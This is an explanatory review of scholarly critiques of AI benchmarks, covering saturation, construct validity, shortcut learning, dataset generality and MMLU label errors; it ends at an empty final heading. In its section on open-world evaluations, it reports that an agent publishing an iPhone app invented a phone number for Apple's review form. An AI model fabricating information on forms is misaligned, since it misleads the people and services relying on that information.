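# Critiques of AI benchmark validity by NLP and AI-ethics scholars

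## Benchmarks, saturation and construct validity

An AI benchmark is a shared set of test items and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a language model, and research groups use them to decide which ideas to pursue. Policymakers also rely on benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 publications critical of current practice, notes their role in the since-revoked US executive order on AI.

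Since 2021, scholars in AI ethics and in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language, have argued that a high benchmark score often shows less than people claim. Four papers make much of this case. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that no dataset can measure general ability. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Bowman and Dahl agree that language benchmarks are failing but think researchers can repair them, and list four conditions for doing so. Gema and colleagues (2024) rechecked the official answers in MMLU, a popular collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and counted the errors. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), an Oxford-led team under Bean reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks to see whether the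 benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure.

### Items, tasks and scores

One item in SuperGLUE, a benchmark of English language understanding, gives the premise "My body cast a shadow over the grass." The model has to choose whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. The official answer is the rising sun.

That item comes from Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), a task with 500 test items. COPA is scored by accuracy, the share of items a model answers correctly, so 450 right answers give a score of 90 and random guessing gives about 50. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun et al., 2019) averages the scores on COPA and seven other tasks, weighted equally, and a public leaderboard ranks models by that average.

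The task here is choosing between two sentences. The phenomenon, meaning the ability the benchmark claims to measure, is causal reasoning. A model with a score of 90 chose the right sentence 450 times, which nobody disputes. Critics dispute whether this shows causal reasoning, and whether results on eight such tasks show "language understanding".

### GLUE and SuperGLUE, 2018 to 2021

SuperGLUE replaced GLUE, which had lasted little more than a year. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed GLUE to reward systems that could handle many kinds of language problem instead of one. It combines nine existing English datasets, which the field already regarded as challenging. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, and whether one sentence follows from another. The test answers for four of the datasets stayed private. Research teams uploaded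 their systems' predictions to a website, which returned the score.

Scores rose quickly. The strongest baseline without pretraining on whole sentences scored 63.7. BERT, a Google model that first learns from large amounts of unlabelled text and then adapts to each task, scored 80.2. By early July 2019, the best system had reached 88.4, above the estimated 87.1 for people without special training.

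GLUE also included a small diagnostic set of sentence pairs that experts had built to test particular difficulties, such as negation and quantifiers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, systems scored 0.42 and people 0.80. The comparison slightly favors people, because the human score on the diagnostic set came from NLP researchers, while the human scores on the main tasks came from non-experts. Still, systems were far behind people on these harder sentences even though they had passed them on the overall GLUE score.

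The SuperGLUE team put out an open call for tasks, received about 30 proposals, and kept those that were manageable for people but hard for BERT. Their best baseline averaged 71.5, compared with an estimated 89.8 for humans. "We believe these gaps will be challenging to close," they wrote. Within two years, Bowman, who had helped build both GLUE and SuperGLUE, and Dahl judged all eight tasks effectively saturated, meaning that top models scored too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

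Meanwhile, other researchers were writing simple tests of the same skills, and the models did badly. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied the GLUE task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right with the shortcut of answering yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. They then generated 30,000 new sentence pairs, half of which the shortcut gets wrong. BERT had scored well on the original test, but it scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Random guessing would score 50%.

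An annotation artifact is an accidental pattern in test items that lets a model answer correctly without the intended ability. The term comes from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018). Crowd workers had written the second sentence of each pair, and they often used "no" or "nobody" when asked for a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier that never saw the first sentence. It labelled 67% of one dataset correctly and about 53% of the one in GLUE, where always choosing the most common label is correct about 35% of the time.

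Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found similar trouble in another GLUE task, deciding whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. BERT and its successor RoBERTa had accuracies of 91.1% and 91.3%. RoBERTa failed every item that paired questions like "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?", treating the two as duplicates. Despite the models' nearly equal accuracy, BERT failed every item about someone's life before and after taking a job, while RoBERTa failed none.

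These results concern only BERT and RoBERTa, models from 2018 and 2019, and both teams tested the smaller "base" versions rather than the leading models of the time. Both teams also chose items on which shortcuts fail, so a score of 0% doesn't indicate how often a model erred on ordinary text. McCoy and colleagues found that adding examples like theirs to the training data made the failures less severe, which suggests gaps in the data as much as limits of the model. The results do show that a model could score above 90% on the Quora task while ignoring who was hurting whom.

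### How common saturation is now

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation across 60 text benchmarks for language models. They define a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and also approach the highest level the benchmark appears to allow. They use "stagnation" for cases where scores bunch together without nearing a ceiling.

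To put a number on it, they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ and divide the gap by its standard error, the amount of noise to expect in that gap from a limited number of items:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when there is no gap and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%. The gap is 0.010 and the noise is about 0.034, so their ratio, R, is about 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

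Akhtar and colleagues class 29 of the 60 benchmarks as having high or very high saturation, meaning an index of 0.7 or more. The share in these classes was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant.

The "nearly half" figure is uncertain because it depends on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate noise. They use the square root of the number of items to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating, and therefore treat MATH-500 as if it had about 22 items. With all 500, its index would drop from 0.92 to about 0.14, in the "low" band, even though the gap would still fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When they tested this choice across the whole sample, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same band.

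The index also takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench, which its makers update regularly, has an index of 0.99 even though top models score about 79%. Some of the 29 benchmarks therefore still leave room for higher scores. However, the study's example scores come from 2025 models, and models have improved considerably since.

Akhtar and colleagues also looked for features that help a benchmark last. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, and several, including the puzzle collection ARC-AGI, remained unsaturated after long exposure. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample are older on average, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that age remains a confounding factor. Expert authorship also does not guarantee that a benchmark will last,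 since they class MATH-500 as expert-written.

Hiding the test data, however, made no detectable difference to saturation. This bears on contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, which may let the model reproduce answers from memory. If contamination were the main cause of saturation, benchmarks with hidden test data should take longer to saturate, but in this sample they did not. The result suggests that a benchmark can saturate without contamination. Developers can tune their models on similar questions until the score rises, without seeing the hidden items, and Akhtar and colleagues think this repeated optimisation against a fixed target explains much of the pattern.

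The evidence for this is thin, however. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so a sizeable protective effect could easily go unnoticed. The comparison also uses public access as a proxy for contamination, without checking what any model was trained on. And the index measures how close the top scores are to one another, not whether leaks inflated them. Akhtar and colleagues cite more direct evidence of contamination from an experiment by Deng and colleagues, in which GPT-4 and Claude filled in missing parts of real test questions with unnatural accuracy. The comparison therefore gives some reason to doubt that secrecy alone keeps a benchmark useful, but it doesn't justify treating scores on public benchmarks as uncontaminated.

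### Construct validity and reliability

Whether benchmark scores are evidence of an ability is a separate question from saturation, and psychologists had worked on it for decades before language models existed. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) define a "construct" as an attribute that researchers postulate and assume is reflected in test performance, such as anxiety or the ability to plan an experiment. No single observation can establish how much of it a person has. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about that attribute or, for a benchmark, about the phenomenon it is meant to measure. It depends on how the score is interpreted, so the same test can be good evidence for a modest claim and poor evidence for an ambitious one.

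For example, marking a medical licensing exam can show that a doctor answered 85% of the questions correctly, but the interpretation that the doctor is a skilled clinician needs further evidence.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between two attempts to measure it by methods as different as possible. A medical exam meant to measure clinical skill is reliable if two versions of it rank a group of doctors in the same order, but it might still be measuring their memory for textbooks. To support the claim that it measures clinical skill, its scores would have to agree with a very different kind of measure, such as patient outcomes.

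Evidence that licensing exam scores predict how well human doctors perform is mixed. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues found that doctors with higher scores on the US licensing exam had lower patient mortality for several high-risk illnesses treated in hospital. The review *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* includes a national study of emergency medicine trainees in which scores on one part of the exam had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.12 with ratings of their skills. These weak correlations don't necessarily mean the exam is invalid, because the ratings may themselves be a poor measure of skill. Cronbach and Meehl point out that the criterion used to validate a test is sometimes no more valid than the test.

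Abulela and colleagues found the exam's link to mortality among people who had also spent years training with patients, so their finding is not evidence about language models that pass the exam. Researchers have to test for the link in models separately. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) describes a first attempt, which compared popular medical benchmarks with real clinical data and found significant gaps. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue more generally that a benchmark score at best measures performance on a particular dataset and learning problem, and that any larger conclusion rests on additional assumptions that its proponents should spell out.

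### Two readings of a saturated benchmark

Akhtar and colleagues treat saturation as neutral because scores near the ceiling of a valid benchmark may indicate that models have mastered the ability it tests. In that case, researchers need a harder benchmark.

The other explanation is that the test was narrow, flawed or leaked. A narrow test covers only the easy or common cases of the phenomenon. A flawed test contains artifacts or label errors, which are items with a wrong official answer or no single correct answer. A leaked test is in the training data. Such defects are common. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, and those 40 were more saturated than the rest. They were also 21 months older on average, so the quality problems may not have caused the greater saturation.

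A score of 95% is consistent with either reading, so choosing between them requires other evidence. Under Bowman and Dahl's check, a clear improvement on a valid benchmark should carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task on the same kind of text.

Both readings can be partly true of one benchmark. Gururangan and colleagues split the test items of the GLUE inference task by whether their one-sentence classifier got them right. The best model they examined scored 88% on the items the classifier got right and 64% on the rest, where guessing at random among three labels would give about 33%. The model had evidently learned something about inference, but less than its overall score of 77% suggested.

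## The argument that no dataset can measure general ability

Researchers usually respond to a saturated benchmark by building a harder one, as they did when SuperGLUE replaced GLUE. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that no replacement can measure a general ability. Their title comes from a 1974 Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. After walking through several of its rooms, he opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

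For Raji and colleagues, a general ability is a broad skill, such as vision or language, that supposedly works in any context. They set aside the larger goal of artificial general intelligence. They also accept that benchmarks are useful, and think the shared-test method behind them still suits the practical problems researchers used it for when it began in the 1980s, such as speech recognition and machine translation.

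### The steps of the argument

Raji and colleagues argue that designers of a real test of general ability would need to choose its tasks systematically or derive them from a theory of that ability. For language understanding, the designers might list the skills it requires and write items for each. Readers of a score would then know what it covered and what it left out.

Neither of the paper's two main cases meets this standard. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that dominated computer vision research in the 2010s. Its creators took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words built in another field for another purpose. They used 12 of its branches, including mammals, vehicles, musical instruments and fruit. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, later described it as an attempt to map "the entire world of objects".

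Raji and colleagues write that GLUE's creators filtered about 30 proposals from colleagues by licensing, format and headroom (room for models to improve). Wang and colleagues actually chose the tasks for SuperGLUE that way, whereas GLUE reused well-known datasets. The error only slightly weakens the argument, since neither procedure starts from an account of what language understanding is.

Raji and colleagues also complain that GLUE leaves out pragmatics (how context shapes what a speaker means) and proper handling of negation. The complaint about negation is only partly fair. Wang and colleagues tagged the items in GLUE's diagnostic set by linguistic phenomenon, with separate tags for negation and double negation, so the set comes fairly close to the systematic design the critics ask for. However, results on it do not count towards the GLUE score.

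The next premise is that every dataset is finite and reflects the viewpoint of the people who made it. Raji and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by Shankar and colleagues, which found that about 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India. They also cite a finding by de Vries and colleagues that searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures for "wedding" and "spice".

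Averaging accuracy across tasks also hides how much accuracy each task requires, because it treats equal percentages as equal achievements. In an example that Raji and colleagues borrow from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, 80% accuracy may be good enough for classifying irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a wild mushroom might want 99%.

They conclude that a benchmark score supports claims only about the tasks in the benchmark, and that adding data cannot make it a measure of general ability, just as adding rooms would not complete Grover's museum. Their concern is partly about how developers interpret scores in practice. In January 2021, Microsoft called its DeBERTa model's above-human score on SuperGLUE an important milestone toward general AI. On their view, the score showed only that DeBERTa did well on eight English-language tasks. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative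 AI Systems* (2025) notes that developers still use static benchmarks in deployment criteria and marketing materials.

### From two benchmarks to all datasets

The claim that no dataset can measure general ability has to rest on every dataset being finite and reflecting a particular viewpoint. Haphazard task selection in ImageNet and GLUE is not enough to support it, because those two benchmarks might just be badly designed, and a more careful team could fix that.

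Finiteness alone is not enough. A poll of 1,000 voters can support a claim about millions, because the pollster knows which population the sample came from. The same statistics apply to a benchmark. If a model answers a share p of n randomly drawn items correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 90% on COPA, a causal reasoning task with 500 items, has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 87% to 93%.

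That interval applies only to the population the items came from, and COPA has no clear population. Its creators wrote the items by hand on topics from blogs and a photography encyclopedia. Nobody has a list of all instances of causal reasoning to sample from. Doubling COPA to 1,000 items would narrow the interval but would not support a broader claim, and in this sense Raji and colleagues are right that more data does not help.

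BoolQ, another SuperGLUE task, consists of yes/no questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph that contains the answer. This is much closer to a sample from a defined population, so a BoolQ score can support a claim about many questions outside the test.

"Language understanding", as GLUE uses the phrase, does not define a population, because it could cover anything from judging pairs of sentences to following a conversation in which the speaker hints at something. Raji and colleagues add that understanding draws on knowledge of the world, which is open-ended, and on a sense of what the other person is thinking, which they say text-only tasks cannot test thoroughly.

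Researchers could still define a broad population, such as all the documents that office workers in one country read in a year, and sample from it. Their choice would reflect a viewpoint and limit what they could claim, but the claim would still be useful if they stated that viewpoint openly. Adding the right data would also make some tests better. If the target were photographs taken anywhere in the world, for example, more pictures from India and China would improve ImageNet. Labeling more data would be difficult, though, since ImageNet's creators said that its scale was already straining what people could label by hand.

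The argument succeeds against the claims of generality people made for GLUE and ImageNet, but it does not show that every dataset must fail. It does mean that anyone who calls a benchmark general has to say which population of problems its items represent.

Raji's later work takes up that burden in medicine, a narrower field. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, written with Alaa and others, points out that medicine already has detailed catalogues of diseases, drugs and procedures. Researchers can use these to define what a test should cover and then check whether it does. The team did so for MedQA, a popular benchmark of US medical licensing questions. It had too many questions on diagnosis relative to treatment, and its short case descriptions mentioned far fewer medical concepts than real patient notes.

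The team then matched each MedQA question to ten real hospital notes in which the same drug or diagnosis was the right answer. GPT-4 scored 71% on MedQA but 28% on the hospital notes, while Llama 3 scored 54% and 48%. When GPT-4 had answered an exam question correctly, it got the matching hospital cases right 29% of the time, barely above its overall 28%.

Alaa, Raji and colleagues conclude that MedQA scores do not strongly predict performance on real cases, but the evidence is mixed. Across the seven models, performance on the matching cases was between 1 and 14 points better when the exam answer was correct, so the exam was a useful predictor for some models. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which lowers its score for reasons that may have little to do with medical knowledge. MedQA is also multiple-choice, unlike the test on real notes. The models are old, so the figures are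 weak evidence of what current ones can do in a hospital.

Few benchmark makers have attempted such a check. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a review of 56 medical benchmarks, found that 45% did not address how scores relate to clinical performance. In an interview for Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Raji called for shared tests based on hospital workflows and records of how people use the systems. This position is more constructive than the 2021 paper's, though Raji again objects to people treating a test as evidence of general competence because it was easy to obtain.

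### Rankings on ImageNet and ImageNot

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, accepts most of the criticism. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he lists common charges such as gaming, bias and poor transfer to the real world, and writes, "All of this is true." But he also argues that benchmarks drove real progress because they reliably showed which models were better, even when the scores meant little elsewhere.

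Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested this severely by building a dataset that matched the scale of the ImageNet competition, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 pictures per category, but was as different as possible in other ways. ImageNet has many closely related categories, including 147 kinds of dog, and people checked its labels. ImageNot's categories are arbitrary and do not overlap with ImageNet's. Software assigned its labels by matching web pictures to categories by their captions, and no person checked them.

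They then trained nine model designs from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet, which set off the deep learning boom in 2012, to much newer ones. Each design got the same tuning budget, so that nobody could use extra tuning to favour the expected order. The nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and their improvements over AlexNet were almost perfectly correlated across the two datasets (0.99). But accuracy was much lower on ImageNot, at roughly 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet.

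An earlier, milder test gave a similar result. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) rebuilt the ImageNet test set from the same kind of source. Salaudeen and Hardt report that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points while the models' ranking barely changed.

These results weaken Raji and colleagues' claim that benchmarks wrongly treated as general pull research in the wrong direction. If the same designs would have won on a dataset with arbitrary categories and noisy labels, ImageNet's odd categories probably did little to distort the choice between these designs. The results also suggest that a comparison between two models can hold well beyond the dataset used to make it.

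They do not contradict the claim about scores, and if anything support it. A model with 85% accuracy on ImageNet cannot be expected to reach 85% on another set of photographs. Salaudeen and Hardt caution against extending their finding to scores as measures of capability. Hardt has also produced evidence for the critics' view of the data. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, he and Shirali conclude that ImageNet's pictures are stereotypical and overly simple, and find that models trained on them do significantly worse on a recreated version of the dataset.

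Model rankings on one dataset do not always carry over to others. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) adapted 19 models trained on ImageNet to six practical problems, such as spotting eye disease and diagnosing sick cassava plants. Among models that scored above 70% on ImageNet, ten more points on ImageNet was associated with a gain of about half a point or less on four of the six problems. For eye disease, other changes such as extra training data still raised scores, so the better ImageNet designs still had room to improve. The satellite image results are weak evidence because most models already scored above 99%.

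The two studies are compatible. ImageNot's pictures came from the web, like ImageNet's, while Fang and colleagues deliberately chose pictures that did not. They also found that early progress on ImageNet carried over to most of the practical problems, but later gains mostly did not. The population of images matters for rankings as it does for scores. ImageNet rankings seem to be a good guide to how models rank on web photographs and a poorer one for medical or agricultural images.

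Hardt's reply also covers only one of the paper's two cases. According to the essay, stable rankings do not extend to language-model benchmarks that combine many tasks, even though scores on many such benchmarks rise together. Adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order of the top models under some ways of combining results. Developers also train their models on different text, so one model's training may have included more material relevant to the test. A saturated benchmark loses the reliable ranking of top models that Hardt values.

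According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. Raji and colleagues reject the idea of fixing "general" benchmarks.

### Weak tests and weak models

Even if a high GLUE score is poor evidence that a model understands language, the model may still understand it. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that NLP researchers reacting against hype often end up implying that systems are less capable than they are.

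Some papers cite the failures of old models as evidence against new ones. In 2017, Jia and Liang automatically altered reading-comprehension items in ways that fooled leading systems but not people. The best system's score fell from 81 to 39 on the harder version of their test. By 2019, a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on the same altered items, with about half the error rate. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as a limit of current systems.

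To see how common the delay was, Bowman randomly sampled ten papers that analyzed pretrained language models at a 2021 NLP conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. The sample was small, and Bowman found a gap of two years at another conference later in 2021. But even two years can matter a great deal. On SuperGLUE's test of what a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance when it had only a few examples to learn from, while DeBERTa reached 96%.

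Adversarial filtering builds a test from items that some existing model gets wrong, so that model scores 0% however capable it is, and similar models tend to do badly too. Bowman therefore suggests that anyone reporting a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether better models exist, and whether the test was meant to trick that model.

Raji and colleagues mostly avoid underclaiming, because their conclusion is about tests, not models. But they draw on Bender and Koller (2020), who argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Bowman finds this convincing if "meaning" refers to the relation between language and the outside world. On that definition, a translation program with a rich internal model of the world would still not grasp meaning if it had learned everything from text. The argument therefore doesn't imply anything about how well a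 model will do on tasks that take place entirely in text, and a score on such a task wouldn't settle whether the model grasps meaning in this sense.

Evidence of ability can also come from outside any test set. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, give the example of Anthropic using AI agents to find security vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. The main aim was to get the flaws fixed, but the work also provided some evidence of what the agents can do.

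Raji and colleagues limit their argument to datasets, so it does not apply to evidence such as an agent finding a vulnerability in a working browser. The vulnerability is a real flaw whether or not it represents a wider set of problems, so finding it is direct evidence that the agent can do some useful security work. A single find does not show how often the agent succeeds, and it is weak evidence of how the agent would do in an unrelated field.

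### Narrower tests and open-world evaluations

Raji and colleagues want benchmarks to return to concrete, well-scoped tasks in a stated context. For broader questions, they recommend other methods. Researchers can write test suites that each check one skill, as Ribeiro and colleagues did. They can also audit a system by comparing its error rates for different groups of people, because an overall score may hide differences between groups, as happened with commercial facial recognition. Or they can study the kinds of mistakes a system makes, or remove one of its components to see what changes.

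These methods also rely on finite sets of examples that somebody chose. The argument doesn't apply to them because they test narrower claims, and because failures are more conclusive than successes. A few clear failures are enough to disprove the claim that a system always handles negation correctly, but a few correct answers cannot prove it.

Kapoor and colleagues propose moving further from the benchmark format with open-world evaluations, in which an AI agent works on one or a few long, messy, realistic tasks. Researchers study a detailed record of what the agent did instead of averaging scores over hundreds of items. People may intervene when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested.

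Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate ability. Scores can overstate it because a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for. They can understate it when, for example, a capable agent fails because a website requires proof that the user is human.

For their first trial, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login credentials. The run cost about $1,000. Only $25 went on developing the app, and almost all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. They could also see from the record that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form, which a pass/fail score would have missed.

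An open-world evaluation does not measure general ability either. The trial shows that one agent could publish one simple app, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such trials are hard to reproduce, cannot cleanly rank models, and show an agent's best performance more than its usual performance. They count a real-world achievement as an evaluation only if someone systematically documents the agent's role. They also recommend reporting success rates over repeated attempts where the budget allows, which requires some of the same counting that benchmarks do at lower cost.

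## What a sound benchmark needs, and the errors found in MMLU

Bowman and Dahl propose repairing ordinary static benchmarks, in which the test items stay fixed and come from the same source as the training examples. This would keep the easy, clean comparisons between models that open-world evaluations lack. In 2021, they believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four of their conditions.

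### Four conditions

A benchmark should be valid, so that a clearly higher score is strong evidence of greater skill. At a minimum, its items should cover the full range of language used in the kind of text being tested and every skill the task requires. They should also contain so few artifacts that no model can get near-human scores through shortcuts. Bowman and Dahl know of no simple check for validity, and they find a weakness in each usual source of items. Users' questions to a product depend on what they think it can do, experts favor the phenomena they study, and crowd workers write many easy, repetitive items. Bowman and Dahl suggest combining sources, for example by having experts fill the gaps in a crowdsourced test.

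A benchmark's labels (its official answers) should be reliable. Some are wrong because of carelessness or vague instructions, but reasonable people can also disagree about the right answer. Bowman and Dahl's example is whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". On such items, people give their own judgment, while a model can learn from thousands of training examples to predict the most common answer. It can then outscore any individual and look superhuman without understanding the text better. Researchers can have several people label each item and discard disputed items, or score models on how well they predict the spread of human answers.

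A benchmark also needs enough statistical power, which is the chance that a test of a given size detects a real difference between two models.

Finally, a benchmark should not reward harmful social bias. Bowman and Dahl propose adding separate test sets that each measure one kind of bias. SuperGLUE already required teams to run a gender-bias test, but most papers reporting SuperGLUE scores left out the result. Bowman and Dahl accept that a system can understand language well and still be prejudiced, so a benchmark that fails this condition might still measure understanding accurately. The condition is more about what the field should encourage.

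### How many items a comparison needs

Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81% accuracy, which removes one in twenty of the remaining errors. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share, but they say that detecting it takes about a hundred times as many items.

When two models answer the same n items, only the items that exactly one of them gets right can separate them. If these make up a share d of the test, the standard error of the gap between the two scores is about √(d/n). For an 80% chance of detecting a gap δ at the usual 5% significance level, the gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Squaring 2.8 gives

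n ≈ 7.84 × d / δ²

If d is 5%, detecting a one-point gap takes about 3,900 items and detecting a 0.1-point gap takes about 392,000, which matches Bowman and Dahl's hundredfold increase.

However, d usually shrinks as scores approach 100%. Models that score 98% and 98.1% miss 2% and 1.9% of the items, so they can differ on at most 3.9%. If d falls in proportion to the number of errors, it drops from 5% to 0.5%, and detecting the 0.1-point gap takes about 39,000 items. That is ten times as many as at 80%, rather than the hundred times as many needed if d stayed at 5%.

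Even so, 39,000 items is far more than many benchmarks have. If two top models differed on 2% of the problems in MATH-500, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 1.8 points or more. The top five models in Akhtar and colleagues' example were within one point of each other.

Large tests are also expensive. Bowman and Dahl calculate that 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, even assuming a simple task that needs no expertise and optimistic working speeds. The alternative is a harder test, which needs fewer items because models differ more on it.

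### Tests built from models' mistakes

Adversarial filtering quickly makes a test harder by keeping only the items that an existing model gets wrong. Bowman and Dahl object that it stops testing skills the filtering model already has, even if they are essential to the task. It can also reward a new model that makes different mistakes but is no better, because the test consists of items the filtering model got wrong and may omit those that only the new model would get wrong. A team could therefore climb the leaderboard by avoiding the data used to train the filtering model, so that its own model makes different mistakes.

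Filtering also concentrates label errors, because a model that answers correctly will "fail" an item whose official answer is wrong. Suppose 5 of 100 candidate items are flawed, and the filtering model gets 90% of the sound items right and matches the official answer on a quarter of the flawed ones. On average, 9.5 sound items and 3.75 flawed ones remain, so the share of flawed items rises from 5% to 28%.

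For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one model from a small panel got it wrong at least once in four tries. The test has 544 questions, in 136 families of four close variants.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. Nearly all the models tested came out after the team finished collecting questions in July 2026, so filtering kept the test difficult for only a few months. Under a stricter rule, where a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on four tries each, the same five models averaged 86%.

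Most of that drop is arithmetic. The five models averaged 96.9% on a single try. A model that always got the same 96.9% of the questions right and always missed the rest would pass about 88% of the families if its misses were spread independently. The stricter score is useful to anyone who needs many correct answers in a row, but it isn't evidence that the models have a large weakness missing from the ordinary score, or that the best models are less reliable than people. Individual human raters got 91% of the original questions in these families right, and the team did not test people on the variants or on repeated attempts.

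Bowman and Dahl's worry about lost skills applies here, because Kelly and colleagues screened out tasks that models had already mastered. The test has 51 families on vision but only three on basic arithmetic, so their finding that 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception partly reflects which questions were kept. They acknowledge that the test is not a sample of everyday questions. The worry that the test rewards models for being different from those used to filter it is harder to check, but filtering with several models from three developers should reduce that risk.

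The team also removed 115 of the 251 question families that people found easy, after auditing them for ambiguous wording, wrong official answers, grading problems and variants that changed the problem. Without a similar audit of unfiltered questions, nobody can say how much the filtering contributed to the number removed. But the audit does show that even questions most people can answer in a minute or two need careful checking.

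### The errors in MMLU

MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students collected from free online sources. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject, 5,700 in total, and released the result as MMLU-Redux. The experts traced questions to their original sources where possible before judging them, and sorted the errors into five types.

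| Error type | Estimated share of MMLU |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
| Unclear answer options | 0.44% |
| No correct option | 0.62% |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% |
| Wrong official answer | 1.42% |
| Total | 6.49% |

Many errors arose when questions were copied. One question about logical fallacies contains only an argument that Timothy is spoiled and therefore inedible, because the instruction to name the fallacy was lost. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that is missing.

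Virology had the most flawed questions, 57 of the 100 sampled, and 33 of those had the wrong official answer. The experts found no errors in nine other subjects.

The overall estimate of 6.49% is reasonable but imprecise. It weights each subject by its size, so it depends heavily on professional law, the largest subject. The experts flagged 18 of the 100 law questions they checked. If that rate holds for all 1,534 law questions, law accounts for about 30% of the estimated errors in MMLU. In 11 of the 18, the experts thought more than one answer was correct, which is often a matter of interpretation in law. Gema and colleagues also had three annotators check five of the subjects with many errors. Agreement on whether a question was flawed ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

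Label errors lower the highest score that a model can expect to get honestly. A model that is right on every sound question and matches the official answer on a quarter of the flawed ones, as it would by guessing among four options, scores

93.51% + (0.25 × 6.49%) ≈ 95.1%

Because of label errors in MMLU, a model with perfect knowledge of the subjects would appear to get one question in twenty wrong. The ceiling is therefore about 95%, so a score of 92% is about three points from the highest meaningful score rather than eight. Most critiques of benchmarks warn that scores make models look too capable, but label errors mostly make models near this ceiling look less capable than they are.

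Memorisation is the main exception, since a model that has seen the test can reproduce its wrong answers. Gema and colleagues suspect this in professional law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on flawed questions as on sound ones. But by their count, most of the flawed questions in these two subjects have more than one correct option, so a knowledgeable model would often pick the official answer without having memorised it.

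### Whether the errors change rankings

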